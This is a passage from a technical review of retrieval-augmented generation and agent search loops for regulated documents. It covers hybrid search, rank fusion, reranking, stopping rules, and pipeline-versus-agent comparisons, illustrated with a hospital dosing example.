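A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. Embedding search can match "renal function" to "kidney clearance" even though the phrases share no words. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that it gives too little weight to rule numbers, defined terms and names, which regulatory questions often depend on.

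Keyword search and embedding search miss different documents, so it makes sense to run both. *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners for BioASQ* (2026) reports that, on 3,986 biomedical questions, the first 200 results contained 80.6% of the relevant documents with keyword search, about 83% with embeddings and 99.3% with both. The first ten results of the combined search contained only 68.7%, so their order still matters a great deal.

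BM25 scores and cosine similarities are on different scales, so adding them directly makes no sense. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each passage's position in the two lists:

score(d) = Σ 1 / (k + rank of d), summed over the lists, usually with k = 60

Suppose passage A comes 1st in the keyword list and 10th in the embedding list, while passage B comes 3rd in both. A scores 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307 and B scores 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317, so B ranks higher. The formula gives higher scores to passages that both methods rank well.

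Favoring passages that appear in both lists is usually desirable, but it can hurt searches for an exact identifier. A passage that ranks first in the keyword list but is missing from the embedding list scores only 1/61 = 0.0164, while a passage that ranks 50th in both lists scores 2/110 = 0.0182 and is placed above it. If users often search by article number, the system should look up the article directly instead of relying on the fused ranking.

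An alternative is to rescale the scores and add them with weights. The financial system above divides each score by the highest one for that question, then weights the embedding score by 0.8 and the BM25 score by 0.2. Weights give the builder more control but need tuning on real questions.

### How a growing collection harms the search

Documents still need to be chosen carefully even when the search methods are good. Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, noticed this problem in a chatbot for the Wyoming Department of Transportation. To measure it, they used 32 questions whose answers were in 16 known documents. They kept those 16 in the index throughout and added other documents at random.

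When the index grew from 54 documents to all 1,128, the share of the first ten passages that came from a document answering the question fell from 75.9% to 28.1%. The search found 97.5% of the answering documents in the smaller index and 75.0% in the larger one. The answers were still in the larger index, but passages on similar subjects ranked above them.

Large categories cause most of the crowding. In Wyoming, 22 documents on traffic and crashes supplied over a third of all passages. A search about safety at crusher site inspections returned highway safety plans, although the answer was in the construction manual. Subedi and colleagues found a similar pattern in six other states' transport documents, where crowding generally affected small categories more.

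Restricting each search to the relevant category, the obvious remedy, did not significantly improve the answers on 200 Wyoming questions. The system answered 25.5% of them correctly without the restriction and 24.1% when a language model chose the category. The restriction did raise the share of the first ten passages that came from the right category, from 77% to about 85%. These figures can't be compared with the 28% above, which counted only the documents with the answer.

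Searching only the predicted category can also make answers much less accurate, because a wrong prediction excludes the answer from the search. On a mixed collection from nine public sources, a small model picked the right source only a third of the time, and correct answers fell from 78.2% to 56.4%. Subedi and colleagues recommend searching both the likely categories and the whole collection, then merging the results by reciprocal rank fusion. This raised correct answers to 82.7%, although a model judge rated fewer answers as fully supported by the retrieved passages.

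Filtering by edition is much safer than filtering by topic because the hospital knows which edition is current, while the software has to infer a question's topic and may get it wrong.

The study also tested a ReAct loop with nine search tools and a limit of six rounds. With Llama-3-8B, the loop averaged 5.50 rounds and 38.7k tokens (word fragments) per question, and half of its runs reached the limit. With Qwen-7B, it averaged 2.26 rounds and 11.6k tokens. Subedi and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen's built-in format for tool calls. With Qwen, the loop answered 24.5% of questions correctly, against 33.5% for a single search, though the two systems used different prompts. Both models are small and far behind current ones, so these results are weak evidence of how a loop would perform today.

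### Reranking and dropping weak passages

A reranker usually scores each candidate by reading the question and the passage together. *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which the combined search returns 50 candidates and the reranker keeps ten.

Reranking often helps, but it can make results worse on regulated documents. Subedi and colleagues found that a reranker made answers mostly better supported on five public collections when the system searched everything, but made them worse on the Wyoming documents, where it promoted passages on the right topic from the wrong year or version. Singh and colleagues cite a test on contracts in which a general-purpose reranker cut recall from 61.06% to 47.54%. Rerankers can also be biased towards new material. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair describe an experiment in which researchers added invented publication dates to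 otherwise unchanged passages, and rerankers based on language models moved the "newer" ones up.

The edition filter should therefore run before the reranker, so that the reranker cannot promote the wrong edition. Builders should also compare results with and without the reranker on their own documents before deciding to keep it.

Systems can also drop passages that match poorly. The financial system discards those that score below 0.7 and cuts the list where the score falls by more than 0.2 from one passage to the next, but it always keeps at least one passage. I would be wary of that last rule in a hospital, because an empty result is a useful signal that the system should abstain, and the rule replaces it with the highest-scoring passage even if that passage matches poorly.

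### A drone assistant with a fixed evidence path

The Zurich assistant combines most of these steps in a fixed pipeline. Immordino and colleagues split the core regulations by hand into one passage for each article, acceptable means of compliance (a regulator's approved way to meet a rule) and guidance entry. This took more effort than automatic splitting, but each passage corresponds to one regulatory unit and a known range of pages.

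For each passage, the software embeds a string containing the title twice and then the text, which gives the title extra weight. It can store this string so that an auditor can see what the search compared with the question. The team also supports exact search, which compares the question with every passage and gives the same result each time. Approximate search is faster because it follows links between neighbouring vectors, but it can miss a close match. For a collection of a few thousand passages or fewer, exact search is usually fast enough that there is little reason to risk missing one.

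The system fuses the embedding and BM25 results with a constant of 60, reranks them, and cuts the list after a sharp drop in score. The language model may answer only from the remaining passages. If they are insufficient, its instructions require it to say what is missing rather than guess.

Immordino and colleagues chose this design because a simple, largely deterministic path from question to evidence is easier to validate and audit. They considered searching a graph of linked facts, but judged that the extra choices about how to extract facts and move between them first needed a separate evaluation.

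Their tests were very small, with three versions of a question for each of five passages. They report that the search ranked the right passage first for 83.3% of questions and in the top ten for 91.7%. These percentages fit 12 questions but not the stated 15, so they are best treated as approximate. The search always found the right passage when questions used the regulation's own wording. When questions were more heavily reworked, it found the right passage for 75% of them, and looking further down the results did not help.

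Finding the passage also did not guarantee a supported answer. Even when questions used the regulation's own wording, the team classed only half of the answers as fully grounded in the sources. When the search returned weak evidence, the assistant tended to write plausible answers that left out conditions, exceptions or thresholds, despite its instructions, so a system that must refuse reliably needs a check outside the prompt.

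In a separate task, the assistant classified five planned drone operations on four indicators, such as the likely regulatory pathway. The team ran each case ten times and took the majority answer. Reported accuracy was 81.8% overall and 66.6% for the pathway, the indicator that depends most on interpretation.

### Searching a graph of facts

In *RAGulating Compliance* (2025), Agarwal, Jomraj and colleagues at MasterControl, a compliance software company, took the approach that the Zurich team postponed. Their system uses a language model to extract facts from US federal regulations as triplets of subject, relation and object, such as "FDA – requires – submission within 15 days". It embeds each triplet and stores a link to the section it came from. When a question arrives, the system finds the closest triplets and gives them to the model along with the original text they link to.

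A graph is useful because it can connect sections that are far apart. In one example, several independent sections lead to the same 15-day deadline for appeals, a connection that someone reading only one section would miss. The links also preserve traceability to the source, provided the user checks the section and not just the triplet.

The evaluation gives little reason to expect triplets to improve the answers. Average accuracy on a five-point scale was 4.73 with triplets and 4.71 without. A language model wrote both the questions and the reference answers, and the evaluation reports neither the number of questions nor a margin of error.

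Agarwal and colleagues also measured how many of the retrieved sections matched the right ones, at three levels of strictness. Retrieval with triplets scored higher than retrieval without them at the strictest level (0.289 against 0.168), but lower at the middle level (0.214 against 0.270) and the loosest (0.075 against 0.081). Under the paper's definition, a stricter threshold can only lower the score for the same retrieved sections, yet the score without triplets rises from 0.081 at the loosest level to 0.270 at the middle one. Either the retrieved sections changed between levels or some of the figures are wrong.

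The graph did have more connections and shorter paths between sections when it included triplets. This may help people browse the regulations, but the study did not test whether they found answers faster or made fewer mistakes. In a shorter conference version, also called *RAGulating Compliance*, Jomraj, Agarwal and Rojkova say the company has deployed the system at scale but give no results from that use.

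They also acknowledge that extraction can miss facts or add noise, and that conditions and dates may need rules beyond triplets. For the pharmacist, the problem with conditions and dates is the main objection. "Staff – halve – dose" is a valid triplet, but it is dangerous without "when clearance is below 45" and "in the current edition". A hospital that wants a graph should use it to find passages, and have the model answer from those passages.

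## Building the loop that searches, reasons and stops

Even with a good index, the loop has to find the right passage, confirm that it is the right one, and stop. A language model that controls the loop alone may stop too early, keep searching after it has enough information, or repeat the same search, so ordinary software has to set limits on the loop.

### The loop as an algorithm

Before each step, the software gives the model a description of where the run stands. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, write this state as:

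H_t = (x, Ψ(D_t), Q_t, t, B − t)

Here x is the user's question, D_t is the set of passages collected after t searches, Q_t lists the queries so far, and B − t is the number of searches left. Ψ stands for a limited view, because the model may receive only part of the collected passages. The run record should therefore store both what the model received at each step and what the searches returned.

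In their system, the model either writes another query or finishes. A system for regulated decisions needs more actions than that, and more checks around them. A reasonable version looks like this:

1. The software stores the question and a list of what the answer needs evidence for. For a dose, the list has the patient's clearance, a threshold from the current edition, and any exceptions.
2. If the run has reached its limit on steps, time or money, the software ends it and refers the case to a person.
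3. The model reads the state and chooses one action: search the guidance, read a section in full, fetch patient data, ask the user a question, or finish.
4. The software checks the action. It refuses tools outside the approved list, invalid parameters, and queries that repeat an earlier one.
5. The software runs the tool, logs the call and the result, and adds the result to the state along with its edition and date.
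6. A sufficiency check compares the evidence with the list. If anything is missing, the run goes back to step 2, even if the model wanted to finish.
7. Once the evidence covers the whole list, the model writes an answer from it.

Only steps 3 and 7 always need a language model. For routine decisions, staff can write the list in step 1 by hand, and simple rules can do much of the checking in step 6. The organisation can test the rest like any other program.

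Mishra and colleagues express the aim of such a loop as maximising the expected value of

R(y, y*) − λ Σ C(a_t)

where R measures how close the answer y comes to an ideal answer y*, C(a_t) is the cost of each action, and λ sets how much weight cost gets. Nobody knows the ideal answer during a real run, so builders can't calculate this step by step. They set fixed limits instead and adjust them after looking at past runs.

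The tools also need careful design. *Medication counseling with large language models* (Sabel, Wingren and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses ReAct agents to advise pharmacy customers on emergency contraceptive pills. Customers name their allergies in their own words, which may fit several entries in the knowledge base, such as potato starch and corn starch. When the model had to extract the term without a tool, it might pick the first match, pick none, or reuse the customer's word. The team added a lookup tool that returns the closest entries, and told the agent to ask the customer a follow-up question if the tool returns more than one. One agent accepts matches with a similarity of at least 0.6, and another repeats the lookup at 0.8, which is still low enough to match a misspelling like "astma".

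Sabel and colleagues' written procedure also gives each step of the conversation a risk level from 1 to 5 and a rule for checking that the step succeeded. They have not yet evaluated the prototype, and they saw cases where a mismatch between the procedure and the actual conversation could make the prototype skip a step. The algorithm above keeps the list of requirements in software, so an omission by the model cannot remove one.

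### The dosing question, step by step

Suppose the hospital has loaded the fifth edition of its guidance but forgotten to change the status label on one fourth-edition passage, so the edition filter lets that passage through. The hospital also keeps a separate register of editions, and its software requires the model to look up the edition of every passage before relying on it. A run might go as follows.

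| Step | Model's reasoning | Action | Result | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The dose depends on kidney function | Fetch the latest clearance | 38 mL/min, measured yesterday | Threshold, edition check, exceptions |
| 2 | The guidance should give a threshold | Search current guidance for the drug and kidney clearance | "Halve the dose below 30", 4th edition, labelled current | Edition check, exceptions |
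| 3 | 38 is above 30, which suggests the full dose, but the edition is unconfirmed | Look up the 4th edition in the register | Withdrawn; the 5th edition replaced it on 1 March 2026 | Threshold, edition check, exceptions |
| 4 | The threshold of 30 no longer applies | Search the 5th edition | "Halve the dose below 45"; the passage refers to a separate section on dialysis | Edition check, exceptions |
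| 5 | The new passage needs the same check | Look up the 5th edition in the register | Current | Exceptions |
| 6 | The dialysis section may change the dose | Read that section in full | Different doses for patients on dialysis | Whether the patient is on dialysis |
| 7 | The record should show this | Fetch dialysis status | Not on dialysis | Nothing |
| 8 | 38 is below 45 and the exception does not apply | Finish | Recommends half the dose, with the evidence from steps 1 and 4 to 7 | Nothing |

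After step 2, the model had a clearance, a threshold and a real citation, which together supported the full dose. If the software had only asked the model whether it had enough to answer, the run could easily have ended there. The edition check prevented this because the software requires it whether or not the model finds anything suspicious. The check works only if the register is a separate source, because a register filled from the same labels as the passages would repeat the mistake.

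The software should keep the rejected passage in the run record, marked as rejected, so that a reviewer can see why the threshold changed. It should also alert staff to the wrong label.

If the hospital had not yet loaded the fifth edition, the search at step 4 would have found nothing. The system should then abstain and tell the pharmacist that it cannot search the edition in force. This is more useful than a general statement that the evidence is insufficient, because the pharmacist can go and find that edition.

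### What the first ReAct experiments found

Yao and colleagues ran their 2022 experiments on Google's PaLM-540B. HotpotQA questions need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. In FEVER, the model must judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or lacks the evidence to decide. The model learned the format from handwritten example runs in its prompt, six for HotpotQA and three for FEVER.

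| Method | HotpotQA, answers matching the reference | FEVER, correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Reasoning alone | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Actions alone | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Best combination of ReAct and reasoning alone | 35.1% | 64.6% |

ReAct did better than reasoning alone on FEVER, where a small factual detail can reverse the verdict, and slightly worse on HotpotQA. Systems trained specifically for these tasks scored far higher than either method, at 89.5% on FEVER and 67.5% on HotpotQA.

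Yao and colleagues sorted 200 HotpotQA runs by hand, half from ReAct and half from reasoning alone. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none with ReAct. ReAct's failures came mostly from faulty reasoning (47%) and searches that returned nothing useful (23%). Most of the rest were right answers whose wording did not match the reference. Looking things up greatly reduced invention, but the model still often reasoned badly about what it found.

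In a new kind of reasoning error, the model sometimes repeated the same thought and action and never got out of the loop. Yao and colleagues suspected this happened because their method always chose the most likely next word. Refusing repeated queries, as in step 4 of the algorithm, stops the simplest loops, although a model can get past an exact-match check by changing one word.

The ReAct experiments capped runs at seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER because more steps did not help. Fewer than 2% of the runs with correct answers used every allowed step. The best HotpotQA score came from a combined method that, if ReAct ran out of steps, took a majority vote among 21 answers the model produced without searching. That fallback would be a bad rule in a hospital because it supplies an answer from memory when the search for evidence has failed.

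*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed the explanation for ReAct's gains on planning tasks. In tests on a text game about household chores, it found that performance depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, and that interleaving reasoning with actions brought no benefit. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could lower performance. This is a serious objection to the 2022 prompt format, but it applies less to current systems, which do not depend on handwritten example runs.

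### Native tool calls and reasoning models

The original software had to find a command in the model's free text. Today, as in OpenAI's *function calling* guide, the builder defines each tool with a JSON schema, a machine-readable list of its parameters and their types. If the schema for a guidance search requires a date, the software can reject a call without one before running the search.

Anthropic describes the cycle of tool calls as a "while" loop, code that repeats as long as a condition holds. Each response includes the reason the model stopped. If it stopped to call a tool, the application runs the tool and sends back the result so the model can continue. This applies only to tools that the application runs. When the model provider runs a tool, the work is usually complete by the time the application sees it. A hospital should therefore run its guidance search and patient lookups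 itself, so that its software can refuse a call and log the exact result.

ReAct used examples in the prompt to teach the model to write a thought before each action. Current models can reason between tool calls without such examples. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* explains that the model considers each result before acting on it, and that the application must send any block of reasoning back with the tool call it belongs to. That reasoning may not accurately explain the answer.

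Builders should budget for reasoning as well as searches, because a limit on searches alone would not stop a run that searches twice but reasons at great length. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* page points to a field that shows how many of the billed output tokens were reasoning. Ready-made loops help with some of this budgeting. For example, Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a toolkit that lets developers control tools, permissions and cost limits.

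A drawback of relying on the provider's format is that the provider can change it. OpenAI requires a newer programming interface for tool calls with GPT-6 Astra, so an organisation that upgrades its model may have to rewrite part of its loop and should retest it.

### Deciding when to stop

*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) compared two sizes of the same search agent on questions that need several facts. The 3-billion-parameter agent searched until it hit its limit of eight rounds on 78% to 88% of questions, depending on the dataset. The 7-billion-parameter agent nearly always stopped on its own, but on 51% to 79% of questions it stopped before the paper's check had found evidence for every fact needed.

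Their check works much like the list of requirements in the algorithm above. It starts from the claims an answer would need. A small trained model compares each retrieved sentence with each claim and labels it a match, a partial match or no match. The run stops only when every claim has a match.

On 511 HotpotQA questions where the larger agent had stopped too soon, having it continue until the check passed or the rounds ran out raised its accuracy from 16.2% to 32.3%. Always using all eight rounds gave 31.1%, so most of the gain came from searching longer. The check mainly saved unnecessary rounds.

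Those results used claims from the benchmark's own annotations, which a hospital would not have for a new question. Claims that a model wrote from the question alone worked nearly as well, raising accuracy across all 1,000 HotpotQA questions by 7.1 percentage points instead of 8.2. Both agents are far less capable than current models, so the percentages would probably be different with newer agents.

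Models trained to search can also stop too early. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of documentation written by AI agents, cites a study in which agents trained by trial and error answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. It also cites evidence that models may follow superficial rules, such as stopping after a certain number of turns, instead of checking whether they have found the decisive fact.

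*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, 2026) studied the opposite mistake, searching for too long, in Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search. On 200 HotpotQA questions, 27% of the model's searches came after it could already have answered correctly. Usually this only wasted time, but on ten questions an answer that had been right earlier was wrong by the end.

Luo then trained a second model to judge when to stop. On 800 new questions, this model cut searches by 3.7%, and accuracy fell from 44.9% to 44.3%. It ended 69 runs early, and in 27 of them (39%) the system could not yet have given the right answer. On the questions used to set its threshold, 91% of its stopping judgments had been correct, but there were only 11 of them. A hospital that sets a threshold this way needs many more examples.

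Luo also explains why a stopping judge can score well in testing and still make the system less accurate. Tests usually count how many separate judgments are right, but in use the first "stop" ends the run, so a wrong "stop" prevents any correct judgments that would have followed. An earlier version of the judge was better at ranking which moments were safe to stop, but it lowered the system's accuracy from 36.5% to 31.5%.

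A fixed list of requirements is safer for a recurring decision, such as choosing a dose, because pharmacists already know what evidence they need. For an open research question, nobody may know in advance what a complete answer contains, so a model has to draft the list, and a person should be able to see and correct it.

Even a run that stops at a sensible point may make some unsupported claims. Rehman and Yeh tested a filter that removes weak claims from the finished answer. It scores each claim on its similarity to a retrieved passage and on that passage's similarity to the query that found it. They used 30 questions to set the filter's threshold and a separate 30 to test it. For each question in the first group, they recorded the highest score of any unsupported claim. For a 95% target, the filter kept only claims that scored at or above the highest of those 30 values.

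The filter made answers more reliable but left many questions unanswered. With GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the share of answers with every claim supported rose from 65% to 89%, but only 17% of questions still had an answer after filtering. On TriviaQA, a quiz dataset, 51% of questions still had an answer, and 96% of those answers were fully supported. The same model wrote the answers and judged their support, so these figures may be too high.

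This filter has two problems for a pharmacist. It scores similarity to the guidance, so it may not distinguish "halve the dose below 30" from "halve the dose below 45". It can also remove one claim and leave the rest, so an answer could lose its exception for dialysis and still look complete. If any required part of a dosing recommendation fails, the system should withhold the whole recommendation.

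### A nuclear licensing agent

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents*, built a loop for reviewing a reactor's Final Safety Analysis Report, in which an applicant describes the plant and explains how it meets the rules. They used two chapters, totaling 512 pages, from the report on NuScale's reactor.

The software keeps the document as a tree of chapters, sections and paragraphs, and gives the model three tools. "Browse" lists the parts of a section, "read" returns one part in full, and "search" finds keywords across the whole document. The agent's state is a graph of the sections it has collected. Showing the agent the table of contents before its first step raised the share of needed evidence it retrieved from 0.45 to 0.89 on questions that need a single piece of evidence. From the second step on, a model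 judges whether the evidence is sufficient, and the run ends after at most four steps.

The team wrote 200 questions, and three language models graded the answers by majority vote. The agent got 81.5% right. A version with the same tools got 43.5% right when it chose each action using only the question and the latest results. This shows that the model needs all the evidence collected so far to choose its next step well. But an ordinary ReAct loop already keeps that evidence in its prompt, so the comparison doesn't show that this agent would beat one.

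The closest competitor was RAPTOR, which builds a tree of summaries in advance and searches it once. It scored 75.5%, answering twelve fewer questions correctly than the agent. If the two systems were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time (p = 0.11), so the study does not establish that the agent is better. Nine of the twelve questions came from the 50 about tables alone, where the agent got 86% right and RAPTOR got 68%. On questions about text alone, RAPTOR led 80.0% to 76.2%. The agent's answering step extracts the rows and columns of tables directly, so better table handling may explain more of its lead than the loop does.

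Jeon and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the benchmark. The correct answer is yes for 98% of the questions that ask for a judgment, such as whether a design meets a requirement, because the document describes a design that meets the rules. A program that always said yes would give the right verdict on 98% of these questions, while the agent and RAPTOR each scored 92.3%. Without the judgment questions, the published figures work out at about 76% for the agent and 67% for RAPTOR. No result on this benchmark shows whether the agent would notice a design that breaks the rules, which is the main thing a safety reviewer needs to know.

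The stopping results also don't fully support Jeon and colleagues' conclusion that the agent reliably judges when it has enough evidence. Runs that ended early were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 78.3% for runs that used all four steps. But runs on easy questions tend to end early, as Jeon and colleagues point out, so the same pattern could appear even if the agent sometimes gave up too soon on hard ones. About two-thirds of runs reached the limit, at which point the agent answered anyway, and those runs produced 28 of its 38 wrong answers. Under the algorithm above, the software would have referred a run to a person if it reached the limit with evidence still missing.

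For traceability, the team added an optional step in which a model labels how the collected sections relate to each other, for example "satisfies", "supports" or "violates". The labels raised the cost per question from $0.076 to $0.215 and the time from 47.5 to 115.3 seconds. Accuracy was 81.0% with the labels and 81.5% without them. The version with labels scored slightly higher (0.93 against 0.90) on an automatic measure of how well the evidence supports the answers.

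Jeon and colleagues claim that the labels satisfy the traceability requirements of 10 CFR 50 Appendix B, the US nuclear quality assurance rule. This claim is much too strong, because the rule's 18 criteria, which include document control, corrective action, quality assurance records and audits, describe a programme that an organisation runs. Software cannot satisfy them by adding labels to its evidence. The labels also contain none of the information the rule requires in inspection records, such as the inspector's identity.

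The labels can also mislead. Three of the 7,391 labels were "violates", and none of the three marked a design that broke a rule. Two concerned systems that the requirement did not cover, and one concerned partial conformance. Jeon and colleagues argue that the labels are helpful because they draw a reviewer's attention to these cases. They also say that "does not apply" and "is not satisfied" have different consequences for a licence, yet their label set has no separate label for "does not apply". An auditor who found "violates" in the record would reasonably think the plant had failed a requirement.

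On 38 of the 200 questions, the graders accepted the answer although the graph lacked some of the evidence for it, so a reviewer could not fully check those answers even with the graph. The labels may still be useful for navigation, but the run record needs to include the searches, the passages and their editions first.

### Ontario Power Generation's three stages

Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company, uses a loop daily on a different kind of regulatory document. The company files rate cases with the Ontario Energy Board, and its lawyers, engineers and financial analysts search thousands of pages of exhibits and testimony. *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's history.

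The first stage was a fixed pipeline that combined keyword and embedding search, reranked the results and put 15,000 to 25,000 tokens of text into the prompt. If the right passage was missing, the model could not search again. The only remedy was to retrieve more text, which cost more and could make the useful facts harder for the model to find.

In the second stage, the model had a search tool. The model retrieved about five passages at a time, rewrote its query based on the results, and could restrict a search to one exhibit or year. The third stage added a written plan, the ability to write code, and subagents, which are separate runs of a model that each handle part of the task and return a summary.

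In the two later stages, the system reads a whole document only if

ΔU > λ_T ΔT + λ_C ΔC

ΔU is the expected gain in useful evidence, ΔT is the extra time and ΔC is the extra money. The two λ values convert time and money into the same units as the evidence. Suppose reading an exhibit is expected to raise the chance of a correct answer by 0.10. If ten extra seconds count as 0.02 and the extra cost counts as 0.03, the system reads the exhibit because 0.10 is more than their total of 0.05.

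The rule is sensible, but ΔU is hard to estimate because the system has to guess what a document contains before reading it. The paper gives no method for doing this and no values for the weights. In a hospital, the estimate should also reflect how much harm a missed exception could do. Reading a two-page dosing section in full will almost always pass the test, so a hospital could simply require it.

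The procedure first limits the search to the right filings. It then goes through the candidate documents one by one and answers as soon as one provides sufficient evidence. If none does, it returns an answer marked as uncertain. Stopping early saves time on a question about one exhibit, but it could be dangerous for the pharmacist, because a document with a clear but outdated threshold would look sufficient and the system might never open the next one.

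Subagents keep the main model's prompt short by returning only summaries, so the searches and passages behind a summary never reach the main model's memory. An organisation that stores only that memory cannot trace the answer to its sources. The software also has to log each subagent's run and link it to the summary.

There is little published evidence on performance. In the company's logs for energy board questions, the system made 67 passage searches and read seven documents in full. These counts show that it read whole documents selectively, but not whether it picked the right ones or read enough of them. De Costa and colleagues sampled 14 runs, six of them on the energy board filings, and the median run took 92.1 seconds. They count all six as successful but report no accuracy figure.

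The longest run in the sample took 223 seconds, although De Costa and colleagues report that complex research usually takes 10 to 20 minutes and sometimes an hour. The sample therefore seems to leave out the long tasks that the third stage was built for. They did not compare the stages on the same questions, leaving that for future work. Their account is useful for understanding what went wrong with each design, but it doesn't show how much each new stage improved the answers.

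### How errors carry over from step to step

Each extra step gives a loop another chance to fix a mistake and another chance to make one. Suppose the dosing run has five tasks: fetch the right patient's clearance, find the drug, choose the current edition, read the threshold with its exceptions, and compare the numbers. If each goes right 95% of the time and they are independent, the chance that all five go right is

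0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774

so nearly a quarter of runs contain a mistake. For 95% of runs to be free of mistakes, each step would have to go right about 99% of the time.

Independence means that the outcome of one step does not change the chances at another. Steps in real runs are not independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower than 77%.

The success rate can be higher because later steps can correct earlier ones. In the trace above, the second step returned the wrong edition, but the final answer was still right. If later checks caught half of all mistakes, each step would in effect succeed 97.5% of the time, and 88% of runs would end without an uncorrected mistake. Mistakes may also cluster in a few difficult cases, such as a drug whose table the software extracted badly. In the extreme case, all five steps would fail on the same 5% of questions, and the other 95% of runs would have no mistakes.

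The figure can be lower because builders who test each step separately usually give it correct input, whereas in a real run each step uses whatever the earlier steps produced. Yao and colleagues found that an uninformative search result could derail the model's reasoning and that the model struggled to recover. *DoGBench* cites studies in which models had trouble withdrawing an inference after new evidence contradicted it, and tended to look for examples that confirmed their first hypothesis. A model that has already compared 38 with 30 may therefore look for evidence supporting the full dose. If accuracy fell by two percentage points at each step, from 95% at the first to 87% at the fifth, only 62% of runs would be free of mistakes.

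Multiplying step accuracies is therefore useful as a warning about long runs, but it predicts their accuracy poorly, so a hospital has to measure complete runs to know how often its system is right. It should also put its strictest checks where later steps are unlikely to reveal a mistake. If a search returns nothing, the model can detect that and try again. But if the software fetches another patient's clearance, the number looks normal and searching the guidance won't reveal the error, so the software should confirm the patient's identity before it returns the number.

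## Choosing between a fixed pipeline and a loop

Many questions don't need a loop. A fixed pipeline runs the same checks on every question and costs about the same each time. A loop can change its plan based on a result, but it costs more and its steps are harder to predict. In direct comparisons, neither design is consistently better, and which one does better depends mostly on the question.

### The best case for each

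A fixed pipeline is easier to validate because there are few ways through it. If every question goes through the same search, edition filter and reranker, the hospital can test each step and know that no answer skipped one. The Zurich team gave its drone assistant a fixed path for much the same reason. A fixed pipeline also makes it easier to find out why an answer changed. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes a pipeline that gives identical output each time, so any difference must come from a change someone made. The paper notes that regulators do not require this degree of reproducibility, but they repeatedly ask that a recorded result can be checked.

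Tang and colleagues note that a loop is most useful when nobody can specify the search path in advance. Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, studied a ReAct search agent built at NVIDIA and found that it succeeded by refining its queries based on earlier results, rephrasing them until it found something useful, and splitting complicated questions into simpler ones. A fixed pipeline can also rephrase and split questions, but only before it retrieves any results.

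### Comparing the two designs part by part

*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compared an "enhanced" pipeline, with separate modules for routing, rewriting and reranking, to an agent whose only tool was search. The comparison used four public datasets: finance questions (FIQA), general search queries (Natural Questions), posts from an English grammar forum (CQADupStack) and claims based on Wikipedia (FEVER).

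Their measure of search quality, NDCG@10, gives more credit to relevant documents near the top of the first ten results:

DCG@10 = Σ (2^l − 1) / log₂(1 + i), summed over positions i = 1 to 10

Here l is the relevance label of the document at position i. Dividing DCG@10 by its highest possible value gives NDCG@10, usually shown out of 100. If a question has one relevant document, the score is 100 when that document comes first and 50 when it comes third.

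| Task | Measure | Plain RAG | Enhanced pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search, finance | F1 | 66.7 | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| Deciding whether to search, grammar | F1 | 66.7 | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| Deciding whether to search, FEVER | F1 | 66.7 | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| Search after rewriting the question, four datasets | NDCG@10 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| Search where the pipeline also reranks, finance and grammar | NDCG@10 | 45.5 | 49.5 | 43.9 |

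For the first task, half of the questions belonged to the collection's subject and half did not. On FEVER, the agent's recall was only 49.3%, which means it skipped the search for about half of the claims it should have looked up. The paper's text gives the gap as 28.8 points, but the figures in its table differ by 23.3. The paper also attributes the low recall to unnecessary searches, which would lower precision instead. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so an F1 of 64.6 with that recall implies a precision of about 94%. Unnecessary searches were therefore rare. More likely, the agent judged that it could settle many claims about well-known subjects from memory. A hospital can prevent this by having its software reject any answer produced without a search.

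The agent's lead after query rewriting came mostly from Natural Questions, where it scored 51.7 against the pipeline's 43.9. On the finance and grammar questions, plain RAG beat both systems by searching with the user's own words. An organisation with a specialist collection should therefore test whether rewriting helps.

In the last comparison, the agent could search again but had no reranker. It searched again in only 10% of cases, and in those cases 53% of the documents stayed the same. This is a good argument for reranking but a weak one against loops, because a builder can put a reranker inside the loop's search tool, as Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest.

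A model judge also graded complete answers to the finance questions. With the smallest of four Qwen3 models, the agent scored 58.4% and the pipeline 51.4%. The pipeline scored higher with the other three, with 95.5% to the agent's 91.8% on the largest. On average, the agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens and 1.9 times as many output tokens as the pipeline, and took 1.5 times as long. It never took more than three turns, so these results provide little evidence about long research tasks.

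### The same search and the same model

*Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test on a newer model. Both the pipeline and the agent used Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, with the same combination of keyword search, embedding search and reranking. The pipeline turned each question into several queries and gave the model the best 15 passages. The agent wrote its own queries, received five passages per search and decided when to stop.

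On 120 questions about government archives, a model judge gave the agent 4.21 out of 5 and the pipeline 4.12, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.65). The agent did better on 41 questions, the pipeline on 44, and they tied on 35. The model scored 2.31 without documents, so access to the archive added at least 1.8 points, about 20 times the gap between the agent and the pipeline.

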